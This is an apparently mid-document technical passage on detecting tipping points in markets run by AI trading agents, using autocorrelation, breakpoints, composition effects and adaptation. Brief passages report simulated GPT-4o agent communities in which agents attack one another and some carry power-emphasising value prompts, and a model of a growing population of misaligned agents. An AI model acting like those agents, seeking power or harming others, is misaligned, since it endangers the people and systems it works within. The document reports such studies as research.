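The remedy is to use breaks to correct the price level but not to restart the search for a trend:

1. Cut the series at the dates in the event log. Then search within the pieces for further changes in level, with a detector that accounts for autocorrelation.
2. After an alarm, cut at the estimated time of the change and not at the time of the alarm. The data in between belong to the new segment.
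3. Subtract each segment's own average level, and estimate φ using only pairs of neighbouring readings from the same segment.
4. Correct each estimate for the downward bias of short records, because a series of ever shorter segments could otherwise hide a real rise.
5. Fit a line to the estimates over time, giving segment i a weight of nᵢ/(1 − φᵢ²), where nᵢ is its number of readings.

This works even if no single segment is long enough to be informative. Suppose φ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over ten segments of 200 hours each. Neighbouring segments differ by only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07, so no test at a single break would detect the rise. But the slope of a line fitted to all ten segments would be about four standard errors above zero.

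Extra breakpoints do little harm while recovery is fast, but a missed step inflates φ. Near a tipping point, a detector may flag slow fluctuations as changes in level, and subtracting these supposed changes has the same effect as using a detrending filter that is too narrow. The minimum segment length should therefore be many times the longest return time the monitor must detect.

An offline method can then check the cuts. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) presents DeCAFS, which allows the level to drift between breaks and so is less likely to turn a slow drift into steps. But in simulations with slow waves and no real breaks, it wrongly modeled the waves as autocorrelated noise in roughly half the runs, which led to more false breaks.

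A line fitted across segments shows only that φ has risen. The same rise could come from one system nearing a tipping point or from a series of model versions that each recover more slowly than the last.

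## Telling a model update from an approaching tipping point

φ may rise because the market is recovering more slowly from shocks, or because a model update shifted the normal price partway through the estimation window. A shifted price only requires a new baseline, but slower recovery may require a rollback. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation rise in both cases, so a monitor also needs longer lags, separate estimates before and after the update, or a direct test of recovery to tell them apart.

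### One autocorrelation, three causes

Suppose hourly prices have a variance of 1 and φ = 0.5, and an update in the middle of a long window raises the normal price by 2. On average, the readings before the update lie 1 below the window's mean and those after it lie 1 above. This adds 1 to the variance, and also adds 1 to the covariance of neighbouring readings because nearly all neighbours are on the same side of the step. The measured variance is therefore 2, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

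Suppose the normal price stays the same, but recovery slows until φ really is 0.75. If the hourly shocks keep the same variance, the variance of the price rises by a factor of (1 − 0.5²)/(1 − 0.75²) = 1.71. If the underlying noise strength σ stays the same instead, the factor is 2.41. The step's factor of 2 lies between these, so the variance can't distinguish a step from slower recovery.

Autocorrelation at longer lags can distinguish a step caused by a model update from slower recovery. Under slower recovery, the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.75ᵏ, which soon approaches zero. With the step, it is (0.5ᵏ + 1)/2, which stays above 0.5.

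Correlated shocks can also raise the lag-1 autocorrelation. News that develops over several hours, or a large order that agents split into pieces, may push the price the same way for several readings in a row. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, give the autocorrelation for this case. If the shocks lose their correlation twice as fast as the market recovers, the lag-1 value is 2φ − φ², which is again 0.75 for φ = 0.5, even though recovery has not changed.

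| Lag in hours | Step of 2 | Slower recovery | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

With 200 readings, the standard error at lag 5 is about 0.12, so the gap between the step and slower recovery is a little over two standard errors. For a step half as high, the gap is about one and a half standard errors. A single window therefore provides only weak evidence for telling the two apart.

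The check also fails if updates keep moving the price up and down. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022) gives the autocorrelation of a simple switching process as (1 − 2p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of a switch at each step. This has the same form as φᵏ. If the normal price switches between two levels every 8.5 days on average, the switching alone produces an hourly autocorrelation of 0.99, which looks like a return time of 102 hours. No choice of lag will reveal the mistake, so the monitor needs a record of when the updates happened.

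### The signature of each cause

Knowing the date of a change lets the monitor estimate λ and σ separately on each side of it:

| What changed | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Separate estimates before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the mean | Up while the step is in the window | Up while the step is in the window | λ and σ unchanged, once each side has its own mean |
| Stronger shocks | Up | Unchanged | σ higher, λ unchanged |
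| Shocks correlated for longer | Usually up | Up | λ looks lower, but a fit to several lags leaves it unchanged |
| More measurement noise | Up | Down | λ looks higher |
| Less measurement noise | Down | Up | λ looks lower |
| Abruptly slower recovery | Up, and stays up | Up, and stays up | λ lower, but steady on each side |
| Gradually slower recovery | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | λ falls on both sides, with no jump at the date |

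Measurement noise affects the recorded price but not the market. Recording the last traded price adds some of this noise, because trades alternate between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. If the noise has a variance of 1, the example market shows a variance of 2 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.25. If the operator then switches to the midpoint between the two quotes, the noise disappears. The autocorrelation doubles to 0.5, which looks like slowing, but the variance halves. The ratio of the lag-2 to the lag-1 autocorrelation stays at 0.5, so it is a better guide to φ when the recording method changes.

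Correlated shocks are the hardest to rule out, because cutting the data at the right date does not remove them. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats them as the sharpest available test of any theory of early warning. To account for them, Morr and Boers estimate the autocorrelation at lags 1 to 3, then search for the recovery rate λ and the shocks' decay rate θ that best reproduce it. Swapping λ and θ gives the same autocorrelation, so the user needs a reason to believe that the shocks decay faster than the market recovers. A second version fits the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation is slow and how much is fast.

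Morr and Boers tested both versions on 5,000 random settings in which the noise drifted. For each setting, they simulated one series with a falling λ and one with a constant λ. With data right up to the tipping point, both versions told the two apart almost perfectly, while variance and lag-1 autocorrelation did worst of the five indicators. All five did worse with only the first 60% of the approach, which is when a warning would be useful. Morr and Boers also used the method to study whether the western Sahara lost stability before it turned to desert some 6,000 years ago. In climate simulations of that change, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation both rose, and according to the fits, the rise came from a falling λ rather than changing noise.

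An agent market will seldom produce enough data for this. The simulations used 20 windows of 700 readings each. With hourly readings, even one window would span about three model changes in the turnover example.

### When the satellite changes and the forest does not

Ecologists have faced a similar problem with satellite records of vegetation, which combine instruments of different quality. In *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023) measured how much a change of instruments alone can move the indicators. They simulated vegetation from 1987 to 2017 with a constant recovery rate and constant weather noise, then added the measurement noise of five sensors that operated over different periods. Any systematic trend in the indicators therefore came from the sensors.

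More measurement noise raised the variance and lowered the autocorrelation, and less noise did the opposite. Changes in the mix of sensors therefore moved the two indicators in opposite directions, whereas real slowing would have moved them together. Smith and colleagues suggest using the correlation between the indicators as a rough check. A strongly negative correlation suggests that the instruments are responsible, while a positive one suggests that something in the vegetation is driving both indicators.

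The result also depended on whether they took the median before or after calculating the indicators. They simulated 1,000 series at a time to represent the many locations in a satellite image. Calculating the indicators for each series and then taking their median across all the series gave a strongly negative correlation, even when the sensors were fairly good. Taking the median of the data first gave a positive correlation at the same sensor quality.

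The reason is that each location's indicators vary by chance. Across 1,000 locations these variations cancel out, but a new sensor affects every location on the same date, so its effect remains in the average. An operator who monitors 100 goods could make the same mistake. Suppose the goods share one fluctuation with variance 1 and φ = 0.5, and each price also has its own measurement noise, whose variance falls from 1 to 0.5 when the data feed improves. The average of the 100 autocorrelations rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the operator averages the prices first, the noise nearly vanishes and the autocorrelation stays at about 0.50. Averaging prices first works only if the goods move together. If they fluctuate independently, it shrinks the signal as much as the noise.

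In two real records that merge several instruments, the global medians of variance and autocorrelation moved in opposite directions. The simulation reproduced the shape of both curves quite well for the microwave record, so the apparent worldwide change in stability came at least partly from the sensors. But at most individual locations the two indicators rose and fell together, as they did in a record from a single instrument. Smith and colleagues conclude that the local estimates are reliable but the global averages are not. They found no safe way to correct the averages, and recommend using single-sensor records where these exist.

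Blaschke, Nian and colleagues (2023) followed this advice in *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest*. Earlier work had found declining stability in the Amazon using merged data. They repeated the analysis with single-sensor records and added a third indicator, the correlation between each location and its neighbours within 100 km. Stability still declined overall until around 2019, so the earlier result was not just an artefact of merging the data.

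### A new model is more than a new sensor

The satellite work applies directly when the monitor's own data feed changes. The equivalent of its advice to prefer a single instrument is to calculate indicators separately for each model version. An analyst can treat a jump on the day of a sensor switch as an error and remove it, because the new sensor does not affect the forest. But a new trading model changes the market itself, so removing the jump could remove the loss of stability that the monitor should detect.

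*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) shows how much switching models can change a market. The researchers ran the same auction, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, ten times for each of three models. Theory predicts a price of $2.00 and six trades per round. With GPT-5.4 mini, the typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from 28% to 12% over five rounds. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 25% in the first round and 28% in the last. The larger GPT-5.4 made only about half as many trades as the mini version because its agents kept improving their offers by a cent without closing a deal. An operator who swapped one of these models for another would change whether and how the price settles.

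An apparent difference between models can be due to chance, especially in short records. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents ran the companies in a supply chain for 12 periods. Without any disruption, the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 times that of customer demand with GPT-6 Luna and 130 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But when Amar reran games with the same model, settings and customer demand, one supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134. If the model had been updated between those two games, the update would have looked like the cause of a 17-fold rise in variance.

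Amar also found that some failed calls looked like decisions. In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each one as an order for zero units. This inflated the variance of orders. It also affected the games themselves, because the companies went without new stock for that period. A monitor should count failed calls separately, because a provider's outage can otherwise look like a new trading strategy.

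### Updates that cause the instability

Besides causing false alarms, a model update can suddenly bring the market much closer to a tipping point. If an update cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour, but λ is steady before and after it, a trend test on either period alone finds nothing. A rolling window that spans the update shows a rise in the warning indicator that lasts exactly as long as the window, which can look like a gradual decline in λ that then stopped. The alarm therefore has to depend on the level of λ as well as its trend. Even then, a low λ doesn't prove that a collapse will follow. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes systems that slow down and speed up again as conditions change, without ever reaching a tipping point.

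A larger update can take the market past the tipping point in one step. Suppose agents with 75% of the trading volume push the price back towards normal and agents with 25% push it away, so that λ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per hour. An update then switches agents with 30% of the volume from the stabilising strategy to the destabilising one. λ becomes 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 per hour, and any deviation grows tenfold in 23 hours. Recovery did not slow before the update, so the earlier data contain no warning. After the update, the monitor would need about four days of data to detect even a halving of the original λ.

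It may not even take a new model. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026), the share of agents was enough. They simulated 22 cars on a ring road and let a language model, GLM-4-Flash, set the speed of some of them, while a standard driving formula controlled the rest. Traffic flowed freely without the language model. The outcome changed abruptly as they added more of its cars:

| Cars run by the language model | Runs that ended in stop-and-go traffic |
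|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 6 of 11 |
| 6 | 10 of 10 |

A staged rollout that paused at 9% of the cars would have looked safe, and one that reached 27% would have failed every time. The threshold also depended on how crowded the road was. At less than half the density, the traffic never broke down, whatever the share of language-model cars. A share that is harmless in a quiet market could therefore be too high in a busy one. (This was a single small model in a simulation, so the numbers themselves won't transfer.)

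*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes incidents in ordinary software, at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in which a temporary problem set off an overload that then sustained itself. Around 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes or code deployments, or hidden bugs. In more than half of the incidents, clients that got no answer kept retrying, which kept the system overloaded after the original problem had gone. Engineers often had to turn work away before the system recovered.

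Once the market has tipped, a rollback may not stop the fall, because the old version may start with a price far from normal and agents that are already selling. This is a reason to roll back a doubtful update early, before the monitor has enough data for a firm conclusion. After any update that reaches a large share of the volume, the operator should also watch the price and the number of failed orders directly. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found that a falling average temperature was slightly better than the usual indicators at identifying the beehive colonies that later collapsed, but it still did not identify them well.

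### Measuring recovery with a deliberate push

The most direct way to measure recovery is to disturb the market by a known amount and time its return. The operator could repeatedly place a modest order that moves the price, choosing at random whether to buy or sell, and average the responses. A step in the normal price or a run of correlated shocks then cancels out, because neither is related to the order's direction.

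Small pushes add little precision, however. The information about λ grows with the sum of the squared deviations from normal. A push of size a, measured in standard deviations, decays as a·exp(−λt), so it provides as much information as a²/2 return times of ordinary observation. A push of one standard deviation therefore provides as much as half a return time, which is one hour in a market with a two-hour return time. Noticing a halving of λ takes 48 return times of ordinary observation. Getting the same information from pushes would take 24 pushes of two standard deviations or four pushes of five standard deviations.

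Pushes of five standard deviations may not be safe. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. After a small surge, it cleared the backlog and returned to normal. After a larger one, repeated requests kept the backlog growing without limit, even after demand returned to 30. So a quick recovery from a small push is no evidence that the market would survive a big one, and a big test push could cause the collapse it was meant to predict.

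In a regulated market, trading to move the price may also count as manipulation, so the operator may have to run the test in a simulated copy of the market or use disturbances that happen anyway, such as a large customer order or a brief outage at a known time. The market's response to these disturbances is harder to interpret, since customers don't time their orders at random.

### An order of checks

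The cheap checks come first, because they explain many alarms without any new data.

1. Check the recording. Look for changes to the data feed, the definition of the price and the number of failed calls. If variance and autocorrelation moved in opposite directions, suspect measurement noise.
2. Look for a break inside the window, first in the event log and then with a change detector. Include changes in a version's share of volume.
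3. Cut the data at the break and give each side its own mean. If φ returns to its old value, the update only moved the normal price, and the monitor needs a new baseline.
4. If φ is still higher, compare the autocorrelation at lags 2 to 5 with φ², φ³ and so on. A faster fall points to correlated shocks, and a floor that it doesn't drop below points to a step that the search missed.
5. Compare λ and σ before and after the break. If only σ rose, the shocks got stronger, which can still tip a market that is otherwise stable. If λ fell, check whether the mix of agents changed on the same date before blaming the model.
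6. Compare the new λ with a minimum set in advance. If it is lower, act without waiting for a trend.
7. If no break accounts for the rise and λ keeps falling from one segment to the next, treat a gradual approach to a tipping point as the leading explanation.
8. If the cause is still unclear and the rules allow it, push the market gently. Start well below the size of its everyday fluctuations, agree beforehand on the point at which to stop, and don't test at all if λ is already near the minimum.

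## Separating a change of membership from a change of behaviour

φ can rise even though no agent trades differently from before. The cause can be a composition effect, a change in an aggregate that comes from who is in the population rather than from how any member behaves. An operator who ignores composition can mistake the arrival of slower traders for slower recovery. But the mix of agents also helps determine a market's stability, so correcting for composition is not enough.

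### Two groups that never change

Suppose an operator tracks the net orders (purchases minus sales) of two independent groups of agents. Each group's orders have a variance of 1. The quick group has φ = 0.2 and the slow group φ = 0.9. If w is the slow group's share of the total, the autocorrelation of the combined orders is

φ = [0.2(1 − w)² + 0.9w²] / [(1 − w)² + w²]

With w = 30%, this is 0.179/0.58, or 0.31. With w = 60%, it is 0.356/0.52, or 0.68. The apparent return time triples, from 0.85 to 2.6 hours, although both groups behave as before.

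The variance meanwhile falls from 0.58 to 0.52. Less measurement noise would also lower the variance and raise the autocorrelation, so the operator might waste time looking for a change in the data feed.

The shares are squared because the members of each group fluctuate together. If every agent fluctuates independently, each type is weighted in proportion to its share, and φ rises from 0.41 to 0.62.

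Autocorrelation at longer lags helps to identify a mixture. At w = 60%, the autocorrelation at lag 5 is 0.41, whereas a single process with φ = 0.68 would give 0.15. A missed step in the price also keeps the autocorrelation high at lag 5, but it does not fall as far by lag 20 as it does for the mixture, where it reaches 0.08.

### Other effects of arrivals and departures

The number of agents also affects the φ of their average. Suppose 10% of each agent's variance comes from a fluctuation that all agents share, with φ = 0.9, and the rest is the agent's own, with φ = 0.2. The average over 10 agents has φ = 0.57. The average over 100 agents has φ = 0.84, because the individual noise largely cancels and the slow shared part remains. Adding agents can therefore make a platform appear to be slowing down even when no agent's behaviour has changed.

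If agents become more alike, the variance rises instead. The average of N agents with unit variance and a correlation of ρ between any two has a variance of

V = [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

The variance of the average across 100 agents, as a fraction of one agent's variance, is 0.01 if the agents are independent and about 0.11 if each pair has correlation ρ = 0.1. Such a jump could follow when users of several retired models all move to the same replacement. If every agent has the same autoregressive coefficient φ, the autocorrelation of the average does not change, so the jump looks like stronger shocks.

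Departures are rarely random. Suppose half the agents use a quick strategy and half use a slow one, and each month 20% of the quick agents leave but only 2% of the slow ones do. After a year without arrivals, 92% of the remaining agents are slow.

Newcomers may also trade unusually at first, for example because they start with cash and buy until they reach their target holdings. If accounts open at a constant rate, agents in their first week make up 23% of a month-old platform but only 6% of a four-month-old one. The platform's statistics would therefore change as it aged, even if every newcomer went through the same start-up phase.

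Turnover itself disturbs the system. Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, treat each arrival or departure as a disturbance. They show that the system stays stable if these disturbances are bounded and the system would settle without them.

*Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2020) calculates the effect for a simple case. Each agent holds a number, and when two random agents meet, both adopt the average of their numbers. The agents would converge on one value if membership were fixed, but newcomers with random values keep replacing random members, so disagreement never disappears. With 100 agents and one replacement for every nine meetings, the paper's formulas imply that the variance between agents levels off at about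 10% of the newcomers' variance. With two replacements for every nine meetings, it levels off at 18%.

Meetings don't change the population's average, so it returns to normal only as agents are replaced, at a rate equal to the share replaced per day. If that share rises from 1% to 5%, its return time drops from 100 to 20 days. An operator who tracked only the average would conclude that the population had become more stable, even though its members disagreed more.

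### Adding up many different agents

A real population contains many strategies, not two. Clive Granger showed in 1980 that the sum of many autoregressive series with different values of φ can have long memory, meaning that its autocorrelation fades much more slowly than φᵏ. *Long Memory Relationships and the Aggregation of Dynamic Models* (Granger, 2001) reprints the result.

Haldrup and Vera Valdés (2017), in *Long Memory, Fractional Integration, and Cross-Sectional Aggregation*, work out a version in which the squares of the members' φ values follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with shape parameters p and q. For a very large population, the autocorrelation at lag k is

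B(p + k/2, q − 1) / B(p, q − 1)

where B is the beta function. At long lags it shrinks in proportion to k^(1−q). With p = 1.4 and q = 1.5, the sum compares with a single autoregressive series as follows:

| Lag in hours | Sum of many series | Single series with the same φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The lag-1 value suggests a return time of less than six hours, yet some correlation remains after four days. Because of this lingering correlation, the usual standard errors are too small, and an indicator will vary more between windows than the operator expects.

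Members with φ close to 1 affect the total most, because hourly shocks of the same size build up into much larger fluctuations in their behaviour. If one of 50 independent agents with φ = 0.5 and equal shocks is replaced by an agent with φ = 0.99, the variance of their total rises by 73% and its φ rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Both indicators rise, as they would near a tipping point, although 49 of the 50 agents have not changed.

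Full long memory requires a large population. In simulations with 10,000 observations, Haldrup and Vera Valdés needed at least 250 series to get close to the theoretical value when memory was strong, and even 10,000 series were too few when it was weak. *Aggregation and long memory* (Leipus and Philippe, 2013) describes "microagents" that evolve independently, so the theory fits agents working on separate tasks better than traders watching the same price.

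### Following a fixed panel

The most direct way to exclude changes of membership is to follow the same agents throughout:

1. List the agents that were active for the whole period under comparison.
2. Add up only their orders at each reading.
3. Calculate the indicators from this total and compare them with those for all agents.

If φ rises for all agents but not for the panel, the membership has probably changed. But at an exit rate of 0.3% a day, only a third of a panel remains after a year, and the remaining agents may differ from those that left.

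A panel also misses any instability that newcomers bring. Brown and Kapadia (2007), in *Firm-specific risk and equity market development*, attribute a rise in firm-specific risk in the American stock market to new listings by riskier companies. Firm-specific risk is the part of a company's risk that does not come from the market as a whole. A panel of companies listed at the start would have missed the rise.

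Researchers dispute this explanation. Bekaert, Hodrick and Zhang (2012) list it alongside a larger group of studies that point to company characteristics, such as growth options and research spending. Brown and Kapadia reply that riskier new listings also explain why several of these characteristics are associated with higher risk.

### Cohorts and constant weights

To include newcomers, the operator can calculate indicators separately for each type of agent or for each cohort of agents that arrived in the same month. Comparing cohorts at the same age, such as in their second month, also removes the effect of the start-up phase.

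However, new cohorts have short records, so their estimates of φ are imprecise. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms: with ten independent groups tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The grouping is only as accurate as the operator's records of which model and strategy each agent uses.

Reweighting combines the groups into one indicator at a constant mix:

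1. Choose reference shares, such as each group's share of trading volume in a calm month.
2. At each reading, divide each group's net orders by its current share of volume.
3. Multiply the result by the group's reference share and add up the groups.
4. Calculate φ and the variance from this adjusted total.

In the two-group example, φ then stays at 0.31 if the original shares are the reference and at 0.68 if the later shares are. Only changes in φ over time are meaningful, because its level depends on the reference.

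Reweighting magnifies the noise of any group that has shrunk. If a group falls from 300 independent agents to 30, the variance of its average rises tenfold. If the group disappears, it can't be reweighted at all. A type absent from the reference month gets a weight of zero, so reweighting can miss dangerous newcomers, as a panel does.

### Splitting the change into two parts

When membership and behaviour change together, the operator can estimate how much each contributed. For independent groups, the aggregate φ is an average of the groups' values φᵢ, weighted by each group's share sᵢ of the total variance. The change in φ between two periods is exactly

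Δφ = Σ s̄ᵢΔφᵢ + Σ φ̄ᵢΔsᵢ

where a bar means the average of the two periods. The sum with Δφᵢ is the within-group part, which comes from changed behaviour, and the sum with Δsᵢ is the between-group part, which comes from the changed mix.

In the two-group example, the slow group's share of the variance rises from 0.155 to 0.692. This raises the aggregate φ by 0.537 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.38, all of it between groups. If the quick group also slows from φ = 0.2 to 0.4, with its variance unchanged, the aggregate φ rises by 0.44, of which 0.12 is within groups and 0.32 between them.

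The split depends on how the operator draws the groups. If one group contains two strategies and their proportions change, the formula counts this as a change of behaviour. The formula also needs extra terms for the covariance between each pair of correlated groups, and traders in the same market are nearly always correlated.

### When the mix is the problem

All these methods work best when the aggregate is a plain sum of separate activities. A market price is different, because every agent reacts to it and helps to move it. Let kᵢ be the recovery rate the market would have if group i did all the trading, so that kᵢ is negative for agents that push the price away from normal. If the groups' effects add up, then

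λ = Σ sᵢkᵢ

where sᵢ is now group i's share of trading volume. In the earlier example, k was 1 per hour for bargain hunters and −1 for agents that push the price away, and shares of 75% and 25% gave a λ of 0.5. If bargain hunters leave until the shares are 55% and 45%, λ is 0.1, and the market takes ten hours to recover instead of two. No remaining agent has changed its strategy, but the loss of stability is real, and a reweighted estimate that still gave λ as 0.5 would hide it.

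The split of φ can also mislead here. When a change of mix makes the price recover more slowly, the orders of every agent that follows the price become more autocorrelated. Autocorrelation would then rise even in a fixed panel, and the formula would attribute the rise to changed behaviour, although the change of mix caused all of it.

It is better to split λ than φ. The operator can estimate each kᵢ by regressing the group's net orders on the price gap one reading earlier and converting orders into price movements. The same formula then applies, with λ in place of φ and kᵢ in place of φᵢ:

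Δλ = Σ s̄ᵢΔkᵢ + Σ k̄ᵢΔsᵢ

In the example, the within-group part is zero and the between-group part is −0.4. Rolling back a model would therefore not help, and the remedy is to attract bargain hunters or limit the other agents. The method needs orders labelled by agent, and its estimates of kᵢ are biased if the shocks are autocorrelated.

Changes in the mix of sectors have altered the stability of national economies. In *The Great Diversification and its Undoing*, Carvalho and Gabaix (2013) calculated how volatile an economy would be if all its fluctuations came from independent shocks to sectors or firms, letting sectors' shares of sales change over time but holding each sector's own volatility constant. This measure accounted for the swings in the major economies' volatility over half a century. Carvalho and Gabaix attribute the initial fall in volatility to manufacturing's shrinking share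 between 1975 and 1985. Reweighting to the 1975 mix would have removed the fall they wanted to explain.

Composition might itself provide a warning. In *Early warning of critical transitions in biodiversity from compositional disorder*, Doncaster, Alonso Chávez and colleagues (2016) propose disorder in the mix of species as an early warning signal for ecosystems.

### A simulated community with births and deaths

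In the GPT-4o communities that Zhang and colleagues described in April 2026, agents entered and left during the runs. Three shared factories had a total capacity of 25 units of resources a day. Each agent needed about one unit a day and began with roughly a week's supply. Agents could use resources to create new agents, and they left when they starved or another agent successfully attacked them.

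The researchers planned runs of 50 or 100 simulated days. Across all 312 runs, the average run lasted 45.9 days with 15.9 agents alive. To measure the autocorrelation of population size, they started communities with 3 to 33 members. The autocorrelations to tell apart were 0.985 (unmodified), 0.989 (desire for power suppressed) and 0.993 (benevolence suppressed).

A single run is far too short to detect such differences. Over 50 days, a φ of 0.985 has a standard error of about 0.024, three times the gap between 0.985 and 0.993. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 2,700 days of data from each community.

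The study therefore pooled its runs and resampled 5,320 pairs of neighbouring days for each condition. Even if these pairs carried as much information as 5,320 consecutive days, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors for benevolence and only 1.3 for power. It would be almost six for suppressing respect for tradition, which lowered φ to 0.958. These figures are optimistic, because resampling adds no information.

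There are also reasons to doubt that φ measures only the distance from collapse:

- A community that starts with 3 or 33 agents has to grow or shrink towards its normal size, and this trend raises φ.
- Zhang and colleagues used only stable runs, which leaves out the collapses that a monitor would most need to recognise.
- A head count has memory simply because most agents survive from one day to the next. With steady arrivals and a daily chance h of leaving, φ is about 1 − h. Departure rates of 1.5% and 0.7% a day would produce 0.985 and 0.993 without any tipping point nearby.
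- With tradition suppressed, the autocorrelation became negative at lags of 8 to 10 days. A first-order model with φ = 0.958 predicts about 0.68 at lag 9, so converting that φ into a return time makes little sense.

Another experiment in the study gives more direct evidence that the mix of agents affects stability. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of agents with a given value prompt from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Average population size changed abruptly at a share of around 25% for suppressed benevolence and around 75% for emphasised power. These thresholds are rough, because there were only three runs per level and 15 agents at the start. But the effect is large enough that a monitor should not always remove the mix as a nuisance variable.

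### Models that assume a fixed mix

Some theories of agent populations exclude composition effects. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model a growing population of misaligned agents but keep the proportions of different models, tools and budgets fixed, so that an average can represent every agent. In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) run their experiments on fixed pools of agents, although they note that a shared system cannot control what outside developers add to it.

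*Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that a fixed population is a reasonable assumption only when arrivals and departures are rare enough for the process of interest to finish between them. In larger populations, the process tends to take longer and turnover tends to be more frequent, so the assumption fails for large systems, which most need monitoring.

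*Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) criticises tools for building teams of agents, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, for fixing the number of agents in advance. In Garnier's alternative, a family of agents with the same role grows while an extra member is worth more than it costs, and shrinks otherwise. Under some conditions, the family sizes cycle indefinitely. If the families had different values of φ, an aggregate indicator could rise and fall with the cycle even though every agent kept to its role.

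## Reading the signals when agents adapt during the decline

Agents can also change their own behaviour as conditions get worse. A trading agent that loses money may place smaller orders, and if many agents do this, the market's recovery rate λ changes too. The level of outside stress at which the market tips then depends on how far the agents have adapted. Population biologists have studied this problem most, in organisms whose traits, such as body size, change while their numbers fall.

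### Stress and adaptation in the same number

If λ depends on the outside stress p and on the agents' average trait s, it changes at the rate

dλ/dt = (∂λ/∂p)(dp/dt) + (∂λ/∂s)(ds/dt)

The term with p is the effect of stress and the term with s is the effect of adaptation, but an indicator calculated from prices measures only their sum. Suppose λ is 0.5 per hour, stress lowers it by 0.01 a day and adaptation raises it by 0.008 a day. The net fall of 0.002 a day suggests the tipping point is 250 days away. But if the agents run out of ways to adapt on day 30, when λ is 0.44, it starts to fall by the full 0.01 a day and the market tips on day 74.

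In *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018) model a population in which the environment keeps changing which value of a trait is best. The population's average trait value follows the best value through plasticity and selection. Plasticity is a direct response of individuals to a cue, without genetic change. In each generation, selection closes a share G/(G + w²) of the remaining gap between the average and the best value, where G is the genetic variance of the trait and w measures how far an individual can be from the best value before it has many fewer offspring.

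For example, let w² be 9 and let the best trait value move by 0.1 per generation, with no plasticity. With G = 1, selection closes 10% of the gap each generation, so the population ends up 1 unit behind and has about 5% fewer offspring than it would at the best value. With G = 0.2, it ends up 4.6 units behind and has 68% fewer. The more variable population may therefore maintain its size while its trait moves steadily, so tracking the trait can give an earlier warning than tracking population size.

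In the model, the trait could shift before the population declined if the environment changed at a slow or medium pace. High genetic variance, high plasticity, a high reproductive rate and a predictable environment made this more likely. Baruah, Clements and Ozgul (2019), in *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines*, show that such factors affect the strength of warning signals from both abundance and traits, and that combining the two improves predictions. According to the summary in *Effect of time series length and resolution* (Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues, 2020), trait signals did better than abundance signals when plasticity or reproductive rate was high, and more plasticity made trait signals stronger.

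A change in a trait is still an ambiguous signal, because traits also change in populations that adapt successfully. The 2018 model covers only the decline and leaves out populations that evolution later rescues.

### Delayed, early and hidden collapses

Adaptation can also bring a collapse forward. Imbert, Poggiale and Gauduchon (2024), in *Intra-specific diversity and adaptation modify regime shifts dynamics under environmental change*, model prey with density N and body size s:

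dN/dt = (r(s) − αN)N − a(s)BN²/(1 + a(s)N²)

Here α is the strength of competition and B is the predation pressure. Larger prey reproduce more slowly, so r(s) is lower, but predators catch them less often, so a(s) is lower too. When predation increases, if fewer prey means less competition, the prey can evolve to put more energy into reproduction, which makes the high-density state more robust. If predation instead selects for resistant prey, their slower reproduction can cause an earlier collapse.

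Evolution had less effect when the environment changed quickly. It could also leave the density different after a collapse and recovery, because the prey had kept adapting in between, whereas without evolution the density returned to its earlier value. For a market operator, removing the source of stress may therefore not restore the old λ.

With some parameter values, the simulated prey switched repeatedly between high and low density although predation never changed. At high density, competition and predation favoured large prey, until their slow reproduction caused a collapse. Small prey then had the advantage, and the population recovered. An operator would find no cause for such a collapse in the event log, because only the trait had changed.

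Diversity did not always help either. In a variable environment, more diverse populations collapsed at lower predation pressure because rare types died out. The model's assumptions partly produce this result, since its term for environmental variability harms rare types most.

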